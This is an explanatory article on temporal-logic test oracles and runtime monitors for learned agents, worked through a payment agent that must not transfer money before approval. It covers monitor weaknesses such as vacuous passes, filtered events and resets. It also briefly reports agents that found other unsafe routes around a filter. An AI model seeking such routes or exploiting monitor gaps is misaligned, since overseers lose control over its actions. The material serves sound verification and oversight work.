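# Temporal-logic specifications as test oracles for learned agents

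## What is a temporal-logic test oracle?

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether the behaviour seen in a test was correct. It can be a person, a second program, a table of expected answers or a formal rule. In a temporal-logic test oracle, the rule is a formula about the order and timing of events, and a program evaluates it on a record of what the tested system did. Computer scientists have used such formulas since the late 1970s to reason about operating systems and other programs that run many processes at once. More recently, researchers have applied them to learned agents, which are systems that choose actions over time using a policy learned in training. Examples include a reinforcement-learning controller that steers a vehicle and a language model that calls software tools to pay invoices.

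In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. They define an oracle as a function from sequences of test activities to true or false. A test activity is either a stimulus, such as an input or the contents of a database, or an observable response, such as an output, a running time or a power reading. The function may be partial, so an oracle need not return a verdict on every sequence. The oracle problem is the difficulty of supplying such a function. Methods for generating test inputs automatically have advanced a great deal, but they do not determine whether the resulting behaviour is correct. Where no specification exists, a person has to inspect the results.

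For some programs, nobody knows the right answer in advance. The survey quotes a description of these "non-testable" programs as written "to determine the answer in the first place". One old remedy is the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently by a different team for the same task. If the two programs disagree, that suggests a fault. This works poorly for learned agents, because two competent agents can handle the same invoice with different tool calls in a different order without either being wrong. Engineers usually train a policy because they cannot write down the correct action for every situation, so they have no reference sequence to compare against.

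A learned agent can also reach the right result by a forbidden route. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies on agents built on language models, gives the example of a rule that authentication must precede access to data. A plan can read fluently and finish the task but still break this rule. The review therefore separates task success from the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the safety rule. The two can differ widely. In one study the review describes, on a benchmark of agents that carry out transactions, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result has not yet been replicated.

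Testers often have a set of rules instead of expected answers. Pace (2015), in *Runtime Verification*, lists a few for a payment system: blacklisted users may not start a transaction, and account balances may never go below zero. Each rule excludes some behaviour but does not determine what the system should do with a particular request, so the resulting oracle is limited. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An oracle built from one binding rule can be complete, since a correct run obeys the rule, but it is not sound, because an agent may respect the blacklist and still pay the wrong supplier. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, treats oracles in general as heuristics that help testers reach a decision but are sometimes misleading.

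### The payment agent

An agent that pays a company's invoices can read an invoice, ask a manager for approval and transfer money. The company has a rule that no transfer may happen before approval. The account holds 1,000 euros and an invoice for 200 euros arrives.

A run is one execution of the agent in its environment, from start to stop. Each run produces a trace, the recorded sequence of its states or events, and the checker receives only this trace. To connect the trace with the rule, someone has to choose propositions, which are named statements that are true or false at each step. This example needs three: *requested* (the agent has just asked for approval), *approved* (the manager has just approved) and *transfer* (money has just left the account). A labelling function determines which propositions hold at each step of the raw run. For the payment agent, it might mark *transfer*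 wherever the bank's software confirms a payment, and *approved* wherever the manager presses a button. Labelling is harder when the approval is a sentence in an e-mail, and a labelling error then leads to a wrong verdict.

| Step | Compliant run | True propositions | Violating run | True propositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent reads the invoice | none | Agent reads the invoice | none |
| 1 | Agent asks for approval | *requested* | Agent asks for approval | *requested* |
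| 2 | Manager approves | *approved* | Agent transfers 200 euros | *transfer* |
| 3 | Agent transfers 200 euros | *transfer* | Manager approves | *approved* |
| Final balance | 800 euros | | 800 euros | |

Both runs pay the right supplier the right amount and leave 800 euros in the account, so both pass a test that compares the final balance with an expected value. They also pass a somewhat better test that checks for an approval and a transfer anywhere in the log, because they contain the same four events in a different order. An ordinary assertion, a true-or-false check at one point in a program, would catch the violation only if the programmer had also made the program record whether an approval had occurred. A temporal formula expresses that dependence on earlier events directly.

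### Linear temporal logic

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic as a tool for verifying programs. The established approach treated a program as a function that starts, computes and stops, and defined correctness as a relation between its initial and final values. Pnueli pointed out that this leaves out operating systems and similar programs, which normally don't stop and whose correctness depends on how they behave while running. He concentrated on two kinds of statement, invariance and eventuality. An invariance statement says that a condition holds throughout the execution. An eventuality statement says that one situation is always followed sooner or later by another, as when a system grants every request it receives. To express these, he used two operators adapted from an existing logic of tenses, F ("it will be") and G ("henceforth always").

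Linear temporal logic (LTL), the version in common use, has more operators. A formula combines propositions with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if the left side holds, so does the right). The temporal operators refer to other steps of the same trace. The definitions below follow Markey's *Past is for Free* (2004), but use the letters O and Y for the past operators that he writes with an exponent of minus one.

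| Operator | Reading | Holds at step *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds at step *i* + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds at some step *j* ≥ *i*, and φ holds at every step from *i* up to, but not including, *j* |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds at step *i* or at some later step |
| G φ | always φ | φ holds at step *i* and at every later step |
| Y φ | previously φ | *i* > 0 and φ holds at step *i* − 1 |
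| φ S ψ | φ since ψ | ψ holds at some step *j* ≤ *i*, and φ holds at every step after *j* up to and including *i* |
| O φ | once φ | φ holds at step *i* or at some earlier step |

Some of these operators are abbreviations. F φ is short for "true until φ", O φ for "true since φ", and G φ for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ fails at no step, now or later. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0. In the standard definition the trace is infinite, so applying the operators to finite logs requires further conventions.

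With the past operator the payment rule is short:

G (*transfer* → O *approved*)

The formula requires that every transfer have an approval at the same step or earlier. In the compliant run, the only transfer is at step 3. O *approved* is true at that step if there is an approval anywhere in steps 0 to 3. There is one at step 2, so the formula holds. In the violating run, the transfer is at step 2 but the first approval is not until step 3, so the implication fails at step 2 and G fails with it.

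The same rule has a form without past operators. Markey gives one for "a grant may only occur if some request has been issued", which has exactly the shape of the payment rule. With the propositions exchanged it becomes:

¬ ( (¬*approved*) U (*transfer* ∧ ¬*approved*) )

The part inside the outer negation describes the forbidden pattern, which is a sequence of steps that ends in a transfer and has no approval at any step, including the last. The violating run contains this pattern, with the transfer at step 2, and the compliant run does not.

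The more obvious formula, (¬*transfer*) U *approved*, is a different rule, although it can be read as "no transfer until approval". Until requires its right-hand side to occur at some point, so if the manager rejects the invoice and the agent pays nothing, the formula is false even though the agent behaved correctly. Many authors therefore add a weak until, written W, which also holds if the left-hand side stays true forever. The formula (¬*transfer*) W *approved* is equivalent to the two correct forms above.

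Pnueli's F and G alone cannot express the rule. For example, two endless runs might each begin with an idle step, after which the first repeats the cycle approval, transfer, idle, and the second repeats transfer, approval, idle. Every kind of step keeps recurring in both, so from any point onwards, anything that will eventually happen in one will eventually happen in the other. A formula built only from F, G and the connectives therefore has the same value at the start of both runs, although the first obeys the rule and the second breaks it. Stating which of two events came first requires some form of until or a past operator.

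Kupferman and Pnueli (1995) note in *Once and For All* that past operators have long been known to add no expressive power to linear temporal logic. Every formula that uses them has a counterpart that refers only to the future and agrees with it at the first step. But the counterpart can be exponentially longer, and Markey lists ease of writing among the benefits of past operators. They are also convenient for oracles because a condition under the past operator O depends only on steps already in the log.

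Even a correct formula can be weaker than the rule its author had in mind. Under G (*transfer* → O *approved*), one approval in January permits every transfer until December. If the company wants a fresh approval for each payment, the since operator can express it:

G (*transfer* → Y ((¬*transfer*) S *approved*))

Each transfer must follow an approval, with no other transfer in between. The formula still does not match approvals to invoices. If the manager approves invoice 17 and the agent pays invoice 18, the formula holds, unless the labelling function produces separate propositions for each invoice.

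### Safety and liveness

The payment rule is a safety property, a class well suited to testing. Leslie Lamport had informally distinguished safety properties, under which some "bad thing" never happens, from liveness properties, under which some "good thing" eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The rule "no transfer before approval" meets this definition because once the trace reads invoice, request, transfer, the violation has happened at an identifiable step and nothing later can repair it.

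P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has some continuation that lies in P. Take the rule that an approved invoice eventually gets paid:

G (*approved* → F *transfer*)

No finite beginning of a run can refute the rule, because however long the agent has delayed after an approval, a transfer at the next step would still satisfy it. With a deadline, the rule "a transfer within five steps of each approval" is a safety property, because a run violates it once five steps have passed after an approval without a transfer. Testers who care about progress often have reason to prefer the version with the deadline.

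Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider use until as an example. The mistaken formula (¬*transfer*) U *approved* combines the safety property that no transfer happens before approval with the liveness property that approval eventually happens. They prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is the smallest one that contains P, and the liveness property excludes exactly the executions that the safety property allows but P does not. For a tester, the decomposition separates the part of a rule that a finite log can refute from the part that it cannot.

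Alpern and Schneider treat a terminating execution as an infinite one whose final state repeats forever. Under this treatment, an agent that terminates after an approval without paying has broken the liveness rule. If the log breaks off before the run ends, the agent may still pay, so monitors for unfinished runs need a third verdict, "undecided".

Several related logics can express other kinds of rules. Branching-time logics, such as computation tree logic (CTL), treat each moment as having several possible futures, so a formula can require that the agent can still cancel the payment from every state it might reach. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds bounds on probabilities, such as requiring that the probability of an unapproved transfer be below one in a thousand. Signal temporal logic replaces named propositions with conditions on quantities measured over real time, such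 as a vehicle's distance from an obstacle. It can also assign each trace a number for how far it is from a violation.

### Proof, finished runs and live runs

Engineers use the same formula in three different ways. The first is proof by model checking, in which a program determines whether every possible execution of a mathematical model of a system satisfies the formula. The model is a finite graph whose nodes are states, each with a list of the propositions true there, and whose edges are the permitted transitions. Pnueli showed in 1977 that a procedure can always decide eventuality statements for systems with finitely many states. Model checking can require a lot of computation. For full linear temporal logic, with or without past operators, it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory.

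Proof also requires a model that matches the system. Leucker (2023) describes model checking as a method for infinite sequences and for white-box systems, whose internal workings are open to the analyst. A language model is poorly suited to this method because its next action depends on billions of numerical parameters and on the text it has just read, and no one can draw the graph of its states. An engineer might still prove that the ordinary software around it behaves correctly, for example that the payment gateway rejects every transfer without a recorded approval, whatever the language model requests. That proof would cover only the gateway, not how often the agent attempts a forbidden transfer or whether it finds another way to move the money.

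The second use is to judge a finished run, which is easy to compute. The checker breaks the formula into its parts and works from the smallest upwards, marking each step with the parts that hold there. For O *approved*, it marks a step if the manager approves at that step or if the previous step has the mark. It then marks every step at which *transfer* → O *approved* holds, and the trace passes if every step has that mark. Markey gives a bound for the closely related case of an infinite path that ends in a repeating loop. For formulas without past operators, the time grows in proportion to the size of the loop's description multiplied by the length of the formula. The checker uses only the log, not the agent's internals, so the log may come from a reinforcement-learning controller, a language model or a human clerk.

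In the third use, a monitor reads the trace during the run and reports the verdict as soon as it is settled. For the payment rule, it needs to store only whether an approval has occurred. If a transfer arrives before any approval, the monitor reports a violation at that step, possibly early enough for someone to recall the money. Runtime verification covers both judging finished runs and monitoring live ones, and Leucker notes that it can also handle black-box systems. Dantas and colleagues sort the work on language-model agents in a similar way, by whether the check comes before, during or after execution. However, a check before execution often examines only the agent's proposed plan, which is much less work than proving something about the agent.

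Runtime verification can work without a model, but *Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that it analyses a single execution trace and so has limited coverage of the possible executions. AIT's *Runtime Monitoring*, a guidance page for engineers, states that such an analysis cannot on its own establish confidence in a system's correctness. A verdict on a finished or live run does not apply to unobserved runs. This matters more for a learned agent than for a conventional program, because the agent may take a different sequence of actions when it processes the same invoice again or when the invoice's wording changes slightly. Suppose the payment agent skips approval in one run out of a thousand, independently each time. A tester who records 300 runs and checks each of them without error still has about a 74% chance of seeing no violation.

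## How does a monitor judge an unfinished run?

The standard definition of linear temporal logic assumes an endless trace, but every test stops at some point. This seldom matters for a safety property such as "no transfer before approval". It matters for rules about what must happen later, such as the rule that the agent eventually pays every invoice. With a further proposition, *invoice*, which is true when an invoice has just arrived, this rule is:

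G (*invoice* → F *transfer*)

Suppose the test stops right after the manager's approval, with the invoice still unpaid. The standard definition gives no verdict on such a trace. The two main ways to supply one give different results for this run.

### Finite-trace and three-valued verdicts

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) treats the finite trace as complete. F φ then means that φ holds at some step from the current one through the last, and G φ means that φ holds at every step in that range. X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step. Under these definitions, the agent has broken the invoice rule because the trace contains an invoice with no later transfer.

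Some familiar formulas change their meaning when the trace is finite. On an infinite trace, G F *check* requires the agent to keep checking the list of revoked approvals forever. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it holds exactly when *check* is true at the last step. The same is true of F G *check*, which is a different and stronger rule on an infinite trace. A tester who copies either formula from a textbook on infinite traces therefore ends up testing only the agent's final action. The invoice rule avoids this problem because an implication separates its two temporal operators. Finite-trace formulas also cannot distinguish odd from even counts, so they cannot express that a trace has an even number of steps or that every second transfer carries a second signature. De Giacomo and Vardi propose an extension with regular expressions that can express both, and checking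 whether a formula is satisfiable stays in the same complexity class.

The other approach treats the finite trace as the beginning of an infinite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts by looking at every possible continuation:

- *false* if no continuation satisfies the formula;
- *true* if every continuation satisfies it;
- *inconclusive* in all other cases.

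The verdict is inconclusive while the invoice is unpaid, since the agent might pay it at the next step or never. It remains inconclusive after the agent pays, because another invoice may arrive and go unpaid.

Bauer and colleagues argue that two truth values mislead a tester, who needs to know whether a rule can still be broken. Their example rule, that nothing bad happens before a program calls its initialisation function, has much the same form as the payment rule. Until the manager approves, a run without a transfer is inconclusive. Once the manager has approved, (¬*transfer*) W *approved* is true whatever the agent does next, so the monitor can stop.

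*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts, based on whether the run so far satisfies the specification and whether that result can still change. The approaches compare as follows for the invoice rule on the compliant run.

| Latest event | Finite-trace | Three-valued | Four-valued |
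|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice arrives | violated | inconclusive | currently violated |
| Manager approves | violated | inconclusive | currently violated |
| Agent transfers 200 euros | satisfied | inconclusive | currently satisfied |

The other two of the four verdicts are "permanently satisfied" and "permanently violated". The right scheme for a test depends on why the trace ended. The finite-trace verdict is right if the agent had finished, and "inconclusive" is right if the tester's time limit cut the run short, so the log needs to record why the run stopped.

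### Rules that no monitor can decide

A bad prefix of a formula is a finite beginning of a trace that no continuation can make satisfy the formula. For the payment rule, the sequence invoice, request, transfer is a bad prefix. It is minimal because the run could still satisfy the rule before the transfer. A good prefix is a finite beginning whose every continuation satisfies the formula. The three-valued monitor reports *false* on every bad prefix, including minimal ones, so it reports a violation at the first step where the violation is certain.

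Some formulas, such as G F *check* on infinite traces, have neither good nor bad prefixes. Whatever the agent has done so far, it might check every minute forever, which would satisfy the formula, or never check again, which would violate it. The monitor will therefore report "inconclusive" after every finite trace. The same is true of the invoice rule.

Bauer and colleagues call a property monitorable with respect to a trace if some continuation of the trace would let the monitor reach a verdict of true or false. They show that this class includes more than safety properties and co-safety properties (those whose every satisfying trace has a good prefix), though people often assume it doesn't. For example, a company might require that the agent eventually send a monthly report and that it never pay a blacklisted supplier. The combined rule is neither safety nor co-safety. It is still monitorable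 because a payment to a blacklisted supplier could violate it at any time, although the monitor will never detect a missing report.

Winkler and colleagues note that every formula is monitorable under finite-trace semantics. This doesn't make the rule about endless checking useful, because under these semantics it constrains only the last step. The practical substitute is a deadline, such as requiring a check at least once every 50 steps.

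### Progression: rewriting the rule after each event

Deciding about all continuations sounds as if it required an infinite search. Formula progression avoids this by rewriting the formula after every step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. The main rules are short:

- A proposition becomes true or false, depending on the current step.
- X φ becomes φ.
- G φ becomes "φ progressed, and G φ".
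- F φ becomes "φ progressed, or F φ".
- φ W ψ becomes "ψ progressed, or both φ progressed and φ W ψ".

The payment rule is A = (¬*transfer*) W *approved*. At steps 0 and 1 of the violating run, *approved* is false and ¬*transfer* is true, so the last rule yields "false, or both true and A", which simplifies to A. At step 2 the agent transfers the money, so ¬*transfer* is also false and the result is "false, or both false and A", which is false. The approval at step 3 changes nothing, because false progresses to false.

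The stricter rule, with a fresh approval for each payment, leaves a more varied trail. It needs a second part:

B = G (*transfer* → X A)

A covers the first transfer, and B applies A again after each transfer. If no step contains both an approval and a transfer, A ∧ B is equivalent to the earlier formula with the since operator. Suppose the agent gets one approval and then pays the same invoice twice.

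| Event | Formula left over | What the rest of the run must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A ∧ B | an approval before the next transfer |
| Agent asks for approval | A ∧ B | the same |
| Manager approves | B | nothing until after the next transfer |
| Agent transfers 200 euros | A ∧ B | a fresh approval before another transfer |
| Agent transfers 200 euros again | false | nothing can satisfy it |

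At the approval, A becomes true and drops out of the conjunction. At the first transfer, B produces a new copy of A. At the second transfer, this copy becomes false because no new approval came after the first transfer, and that makes the whole conjunction false.

Rewriting alone can miss a violation. For example, an agent might be required to make a transfer eventually, but never after a rejection. If the manager rejects the first invoice, the leftover formula contains both F *transfer* and G ¬*transfer*. No run can satisfy both, but none of the rewriting rules above turns them into false, so a monitor that only rewrites would wait for a transfer. Winkler and colleagues therefore add a satisfiability check, in which a solver determines whether any continuation could satisfy the leftover formula. At each step, their monitor also progresses the formula a second time, as if the run ended there,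 and the two results determine which of the four verdicts applies.

### Automata: working out every case in advance

The fresh-approval rule can produce only three different leftover formulas. An engineer can compute them before the run and store them as the states of a finite automaton, a machine that reads one event at a time and looks up its next state in a fixed table.

| State | Request | Approval | Transfer |
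|---|---|---|---|
| Locked (A ∧ B), the initial state | Locked | Open | Violated |
| Open (B) | Open | Open | Locked |
| Violated (false) | Violated | Violated | Violated |

On the run with the double payment, the automaton starts in Locked, stays there for one step, then moves to Open, back to Locked, and finally to Violated. Bauer and colleagues give a general construction that turns any formula of linear temporal logic into such an automaton, with as few states as possible and each state labelled true, false or inconclusive.

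Once the table exists, the monitor needs only one lookup per event. Building the table can take far more time and memory, because in the worst case the number of states is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, growing like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. Progression needs no preparation, but one step can double the size of the formula, so a careless implementation can run out of memory on a long trace. With suitable simplification, the leftover formulas eventually repeat, and the monitor can reuse earlier results.

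Winkler and colleagues measured the trade-off with a 180-second limit for each pair of a formula and a trace. One of their two test sets had 3,637 pairs based on logs of real business processes, where each formula was a large conjunction of rules that a program had inferred from the log. The automaton monitors finished 2,621 of them and progression finished 3,535. Almost all the automaton timeouts occurred during construction. Where both methods finished, automata were about twice as fast on average. Running both in parallel and switching to the automaton once it was ready solved 3,577 pairs. An automaton is still the natural choice for checking a handful of short rules on thousands of runs, since it has to be built only once.

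The form of the rule also affects how much computation it takes to build a monitor. De Giacomo and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, find that building an automaton takes exponentially less computation for formulas that use only past operators. Translating an existing future formula into that form takes a lot of computation, so the saving applies when the rule is written with past operators from the start.

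Progression works better than automata when the rules change or someone asks for an explanation. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) chose it for TRAC, the auditing algorithm in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, partly because they could add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything. Progression also keeps each rule readable, so the monitor can identify the broken rule and show what the agent still had to do. A single automaton for 40 rules shows only that the run has violated their conjunction. Building 40 small automata would identify the broken rule but miss conflicts between rules, such as the one between the mandatory transfer and the rejection.

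### Payees and clocks

A finance department might also require that the manager have approved *this payee* within the last 24 hours. The formulas so far cannot express this for every possible payee. Adding a separate proposition for each known supplier would not be enough, because a fraudulent invoice may well name an account that isn't on any list.

A 24-hour limit does not correspond to a fixed number of steps, because an agent may log three events in a day or three thousand. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), a temporal monitor for an incident-response agent requires an approval within the last six monitor steps before a repair. Ferrando warns that such a bound depends on which events reach the monitor. If an engineer filters out diagnostic messages to save processing time, fewer steps separate an old approval from the repair, and the monitor accepts a repair it would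 have rejected.

Metric first-order temporal logic handles both problems. "First-order" means that events carry data and that the formula can quantify over it, and "metric" means that temporal operators carry time intervals. With timestamps in hours, the rule is:

G ∀p ( *transfer*(p) → O₍₀,₂₄₎ *approved*(p) )

Here the interval on O includes both endpoints. For every payee p, a transfer to p must have an approval of p at the same time or at most 24 hours earlier. A second variable for the amount would also stop the agent from using an approval for 200 euros to pay 2,000.

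In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used MonPoly, an established monitor for the logic, to check a rule of this form about consent to data exports. Their log has consents at hours 0 and 50 and exports at hours 12, 48 and 60. MonPoly flagged only the export at hour 48, when the latest consent was two days old. They wrote the log themselves, so the result demonstrates what the language can express but doesn't measure how often agents act on stale consent.

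MonPoly searches for violations, so the user gives it the negated pattern:

*transfer*(p) ∧ ¬O₍₀,₂₄₎ *approved*(p)

At each timestamp, MonPoly computes a table of the payees who have just received a transfer without an approval in the last 24 hours. It stores recent approvals with their times and discards them when they leave the window. Suppose the manager approves supplier Alba at 9:00 on Monday and supplier Brandt at 15:00. At 10:00 on Tuesday the window contains only Brandt's approval, so a transfer to Alba puts Alba in the table of violations. Without the 24-hour limit, the monitor would have to store every payee ever approved, and its memory use would grow with the supplier list. The pattern also has to start from a finite table. MonPoly can start with the few payees who have just received a transfer and remove the approved ones, whereas a table of all payees without a recent approval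 would have to include every other possible account number.

Kekatos and colleagues compare MonPoly with several alternatives. DejaVu also handles data and past operators, but needs an extension for time windows. VeriMon is a version of MonPoly's core with a machine-checked proof of correctness. TeSSLa and RTLola compute over streams of values and are strong on numerical rules, but weaker at matching arbitrary payee names across events. On one rule without time limits, MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu agreed on all 347 violations in a set of recorded agent runs, so the choice of tool mattered little for a rule that all three could check.

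*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that past-time temporal logic can express "a drift alarm fires within k steps" but has no natural way to bound a false-positive rate over a rolling window. Bounding such a rate calls for a logic with counting and averaging, or for a stream language. Monitoring is also harder in principle when formulas compare quantities across steps, because no algorithm can then give the correct verdict in every case. On 36 such problems from the literature, the progression monitor of Winkler and colleagues finished 32 and their automaton monitor finished 19.

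Ferrando compared monitors on scripted runs with six unsafe and 28 safe requests. A temporal monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, because it had no data on where a report was going and relied on a wrong label for its contents. A small program that inspected reports also let two through, because it had no record of approvals. Used together, they stopped all six and blocked no safe requests. In a second experiment, Ferrando removed the identifiers that tied each approval to its incident, and the monitors allowed a report on one incident based on an approval for another. These tests are small and constructed, but the errors are consistent with the data each monitor lacked.

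### Passing because nothing happened

An agent that never transfers money satisfies G (*transfer* → O *approved*) in every run, because the implication holds at every step where its left side, *transfer*, is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The verdict is correct for the run, but it provides almost no evidence about how the agent behaves when it does transfer money.

This effect can be large in a test suite. Suppose an agent skips approval in one transfer out of 50, independently each time, and a tester records 300 runs without a violation. If every run contained one transfer, the chance of a clean result would be about 0.2%. If the agent declined or got stuck in 270 runs and made one transfer in each of the other 30, the chance would be about 55%. The suite shows 300 passes in both cases. The tester can distinguish them by also evaluating F *transfer* on each trace and reporting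 how many passes included a transfer.

A broad assumption in front of a rule can cause the same trouble. An engineer might excuse the agent from paying when the bank's service is down by writing:

G *available* → G (*invoice* → F *transfer*)

A one-second outage makes the left side of the implication false for the whole run. The formula is then true on every continuation, so a three-valued monitor reports *true* and stops, and the agent can ignore all later invoices. If the condition is moved inside, as in G ((*invoice* ∧ *available*) → F *transfer*), the agent can ignore only the invoices that arrive during an outage.

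### After the first violation

The opposite problem arises after a monitor reports a violation. The automaton above has no arrow out of Violated. This works for deciding whether a run obeyed the rule, but if an agent breaks the rule on 2 January, an auditor reading that year's logs learns nothing about the rest of the year. The consequences are worse when the monitor decides whether to let requests through. Ferrando describes how one rejected attempt leaves such a monitor in its violated state, so that it rejects every later request, including those with a valid approval.

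Restarting the monitor after each violation is the obvious repair, and Alamdari and colleagues use a variant of TRAC with a reset to measure how often an agent breaks a rule. A reset can erase history that the rule still needs, however. Take the rule that the agent must make no transfer once the company has frozen the account:

G (*frozen* → G ¬*transfer*)

The company freezes the account, and the agent then makes two transfers. After the freeze, the leftover formula includes G ¬*transfer*, which the first transfer makes false. The reset then restores the original formula, which doesn't record the freeze, so the second transfer passes.

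Writing the rule with a past operator avoids this. With G (*transfer* → ¬O *frozen*), the monitor can evaluate the part inside G separately at each step and report every step where it is false. O *frozen* remains true after the first violation, so the monitor flags both transfers. Ferrando's temporal monitor works this way. After rejecting a request, it allowed later valid ones, and the approval history stayed intact.

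A monitor that blocks requests also has to distinguish an attempt from a completed action. Suppose the manager approves a payment, the agent tries to send it to the wrong account number, and another check stops the transfer. Under the fresh-approval rule, a monitor that counts the attempt as a transfer would treat the approval as used and reject the corrected payment, although no money has left the account. The log therefore needs separate propositions for a requested transfer and a completed one.

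## How far is a run from breaking a rule?

A monitor gives the same verdict to a run that passes comfortably and one that barely passes. For example, if a delivery robot's learned controller must always keep it at least 2 metres from people in a warehouse, a run in which the robot never comes closer than 9 metres passes, and so does a run in which it gets as close as 2.01 metres. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) plots two signals that both satisfy the rule "after dropping below −10, rise above 10 within 2 time units". One of them barely satisfies it, and a little added noise makes it fail.

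Pass/fail verdicts alone also can't guide a search for violations. If a robot passes from all 50 starting positions a tester tries, the verdicts don't show which position came closest to a failure. A number measuring how far each run was from breaking the rule would show this, and the tester could then try more positions near the one with the lowest number.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

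Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004. STL formulas contain predicates on measured quantities, such as d ≥ 2, where d is the robot's distance in metres from the nearest person. The formula F₍₀,₁₀₎ φ means that φ holds at some moment within the next 10 seconds. Fainekos and Pappas showed how to give a temporal formula a numerical value instead of true or false, and Donzé and Maler (2010) developed such values for STL. This value is called the robustness of the run, and a program computes it by starting with the smallest parts of the formula and working up.

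| Formula | Robustness at time *t* |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ c | the margin f(x) − c at time *t* |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two |
| G φ | the smallest robustness of φ at any time from *t* onwards, within the time limit |
| F φ | the largest robustness of φ at any time from *t* onwards, within the time limit |
| φ U ψ | the maximum, over all times *t*′ within the limit, of min(robustness of ψ at *t*′, lowest robustness of φ from *t* until just before *t*′) |

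For the rule G (d ≥ 2), suppose the log has one reading per second: 5, 4, 2.5, 3 and 6 metres. The margins are 3, 2, 0.5, 1 and 4. G means "always", so the robustness is the smallest margin, 0.5. If the third reading were 1.5 metres instead of 2.5, its margin and the robustness of the whole run would both be −0.5.

Robustness takes a little more work to compute for until. Suppose the robot has to keep its distance only until it is within 1 metre of its charging dock, and its distances q from the dock in the original run are 8, 5, 3, 0.6 and 0.2 metres. The formula is (d ≥ 2) U (q ≤ 1), and the margins of q ≤ 1 are −7, −4, −2, 0.4 and 0.8. For each reading, the program takes the smaller of the dock margin at that reading and the lowest margin of d ≥ 2 before it. This gives −7, −4, −2, 0.4 and 0.5, and the robustness is the largest of these, 0.5. The robot satisfies the rule at the fourth reading,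 but the fifth gives a slightly larger margin.

### What the number guarantees

A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Conventions differ when the robustness is zero. *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* (Madsen, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2018) counts zero as satisfaction and accepts that a signal can then satisfy both a formula and its negation.

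The size of the number also gives a margin for error. Fainekos and Pappas define the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment, and prove that if a signal has robustness ε, every signal closer to it than ε gets the same verdict. In the run with robustness 0.5, the distance sensor could therefore have been wrong by 0.4 metres at every reading, and the robot would still have obeyed the rule.

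Fainekos and Pappas show that this computed robustness can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, but never larger. For example, every value of d satisfies "d ≥ 2 or d ≤ 3", so no disturbance could break the rule. Yet at d = 2.5 both margins are 0.5, so the computed robustness is also 0.5. The computed robustness equals the true distance for the 2-metre rule but not for this one, although Madsen and colleagues state the equality as a general result.

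A log also leaves out whatever happened between readings. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous signal. Roughly, the signal must not be able to change more between samples than the robustness allows. With one reading per second, every moment is at most half a second from a reading. If the distance between robot and person can change by at most 1 metre per second, it stays within 0.5 metres of the nearest reading, so a robustness of 0.5 is enough. A larger robustness is needed if someone can run towards the robot at 4 metres per second.

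### The worst moment and the choice of units

Because "always" takes a minimum, a run's robustness depends only on its worst moment. A run with readings of 5, 4, 1.5, 3 and 6 metres has robustness −0.5, and so does a run with five readings of 1.5 metres. A run with one reading of 1.4 metres and four of 5 metres has robustness −0.6, so it ranks below the run that broke the rule at all five readings.

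The robustness of an "and" is the smallest margin among its conditions, so the larger margins don't affect it. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. If six conditions each have a margin of 1, raising five of those margins to 10 leaves the robustness at 1.

The minimum also compares numbers in different units. Suppose the robot must keep at least 2 metres away and drive at no more than 10 km/h, and consider one moment from each of two runs:

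| | Distance margin | Speed margin | Robustness with speed in km/h | Robustness with speed in m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast run | 0.5 m | 1 km/h (0.28 m/s) | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Slow run | 0.4 m | 4 km/h (1.11 m/s) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The fast run ranks higher when speed is measured in km/h, but the slow run ranks higher when it is measured in metres per second. Changing the units never changes the sign of a score, so the verdicts stay the same, but the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

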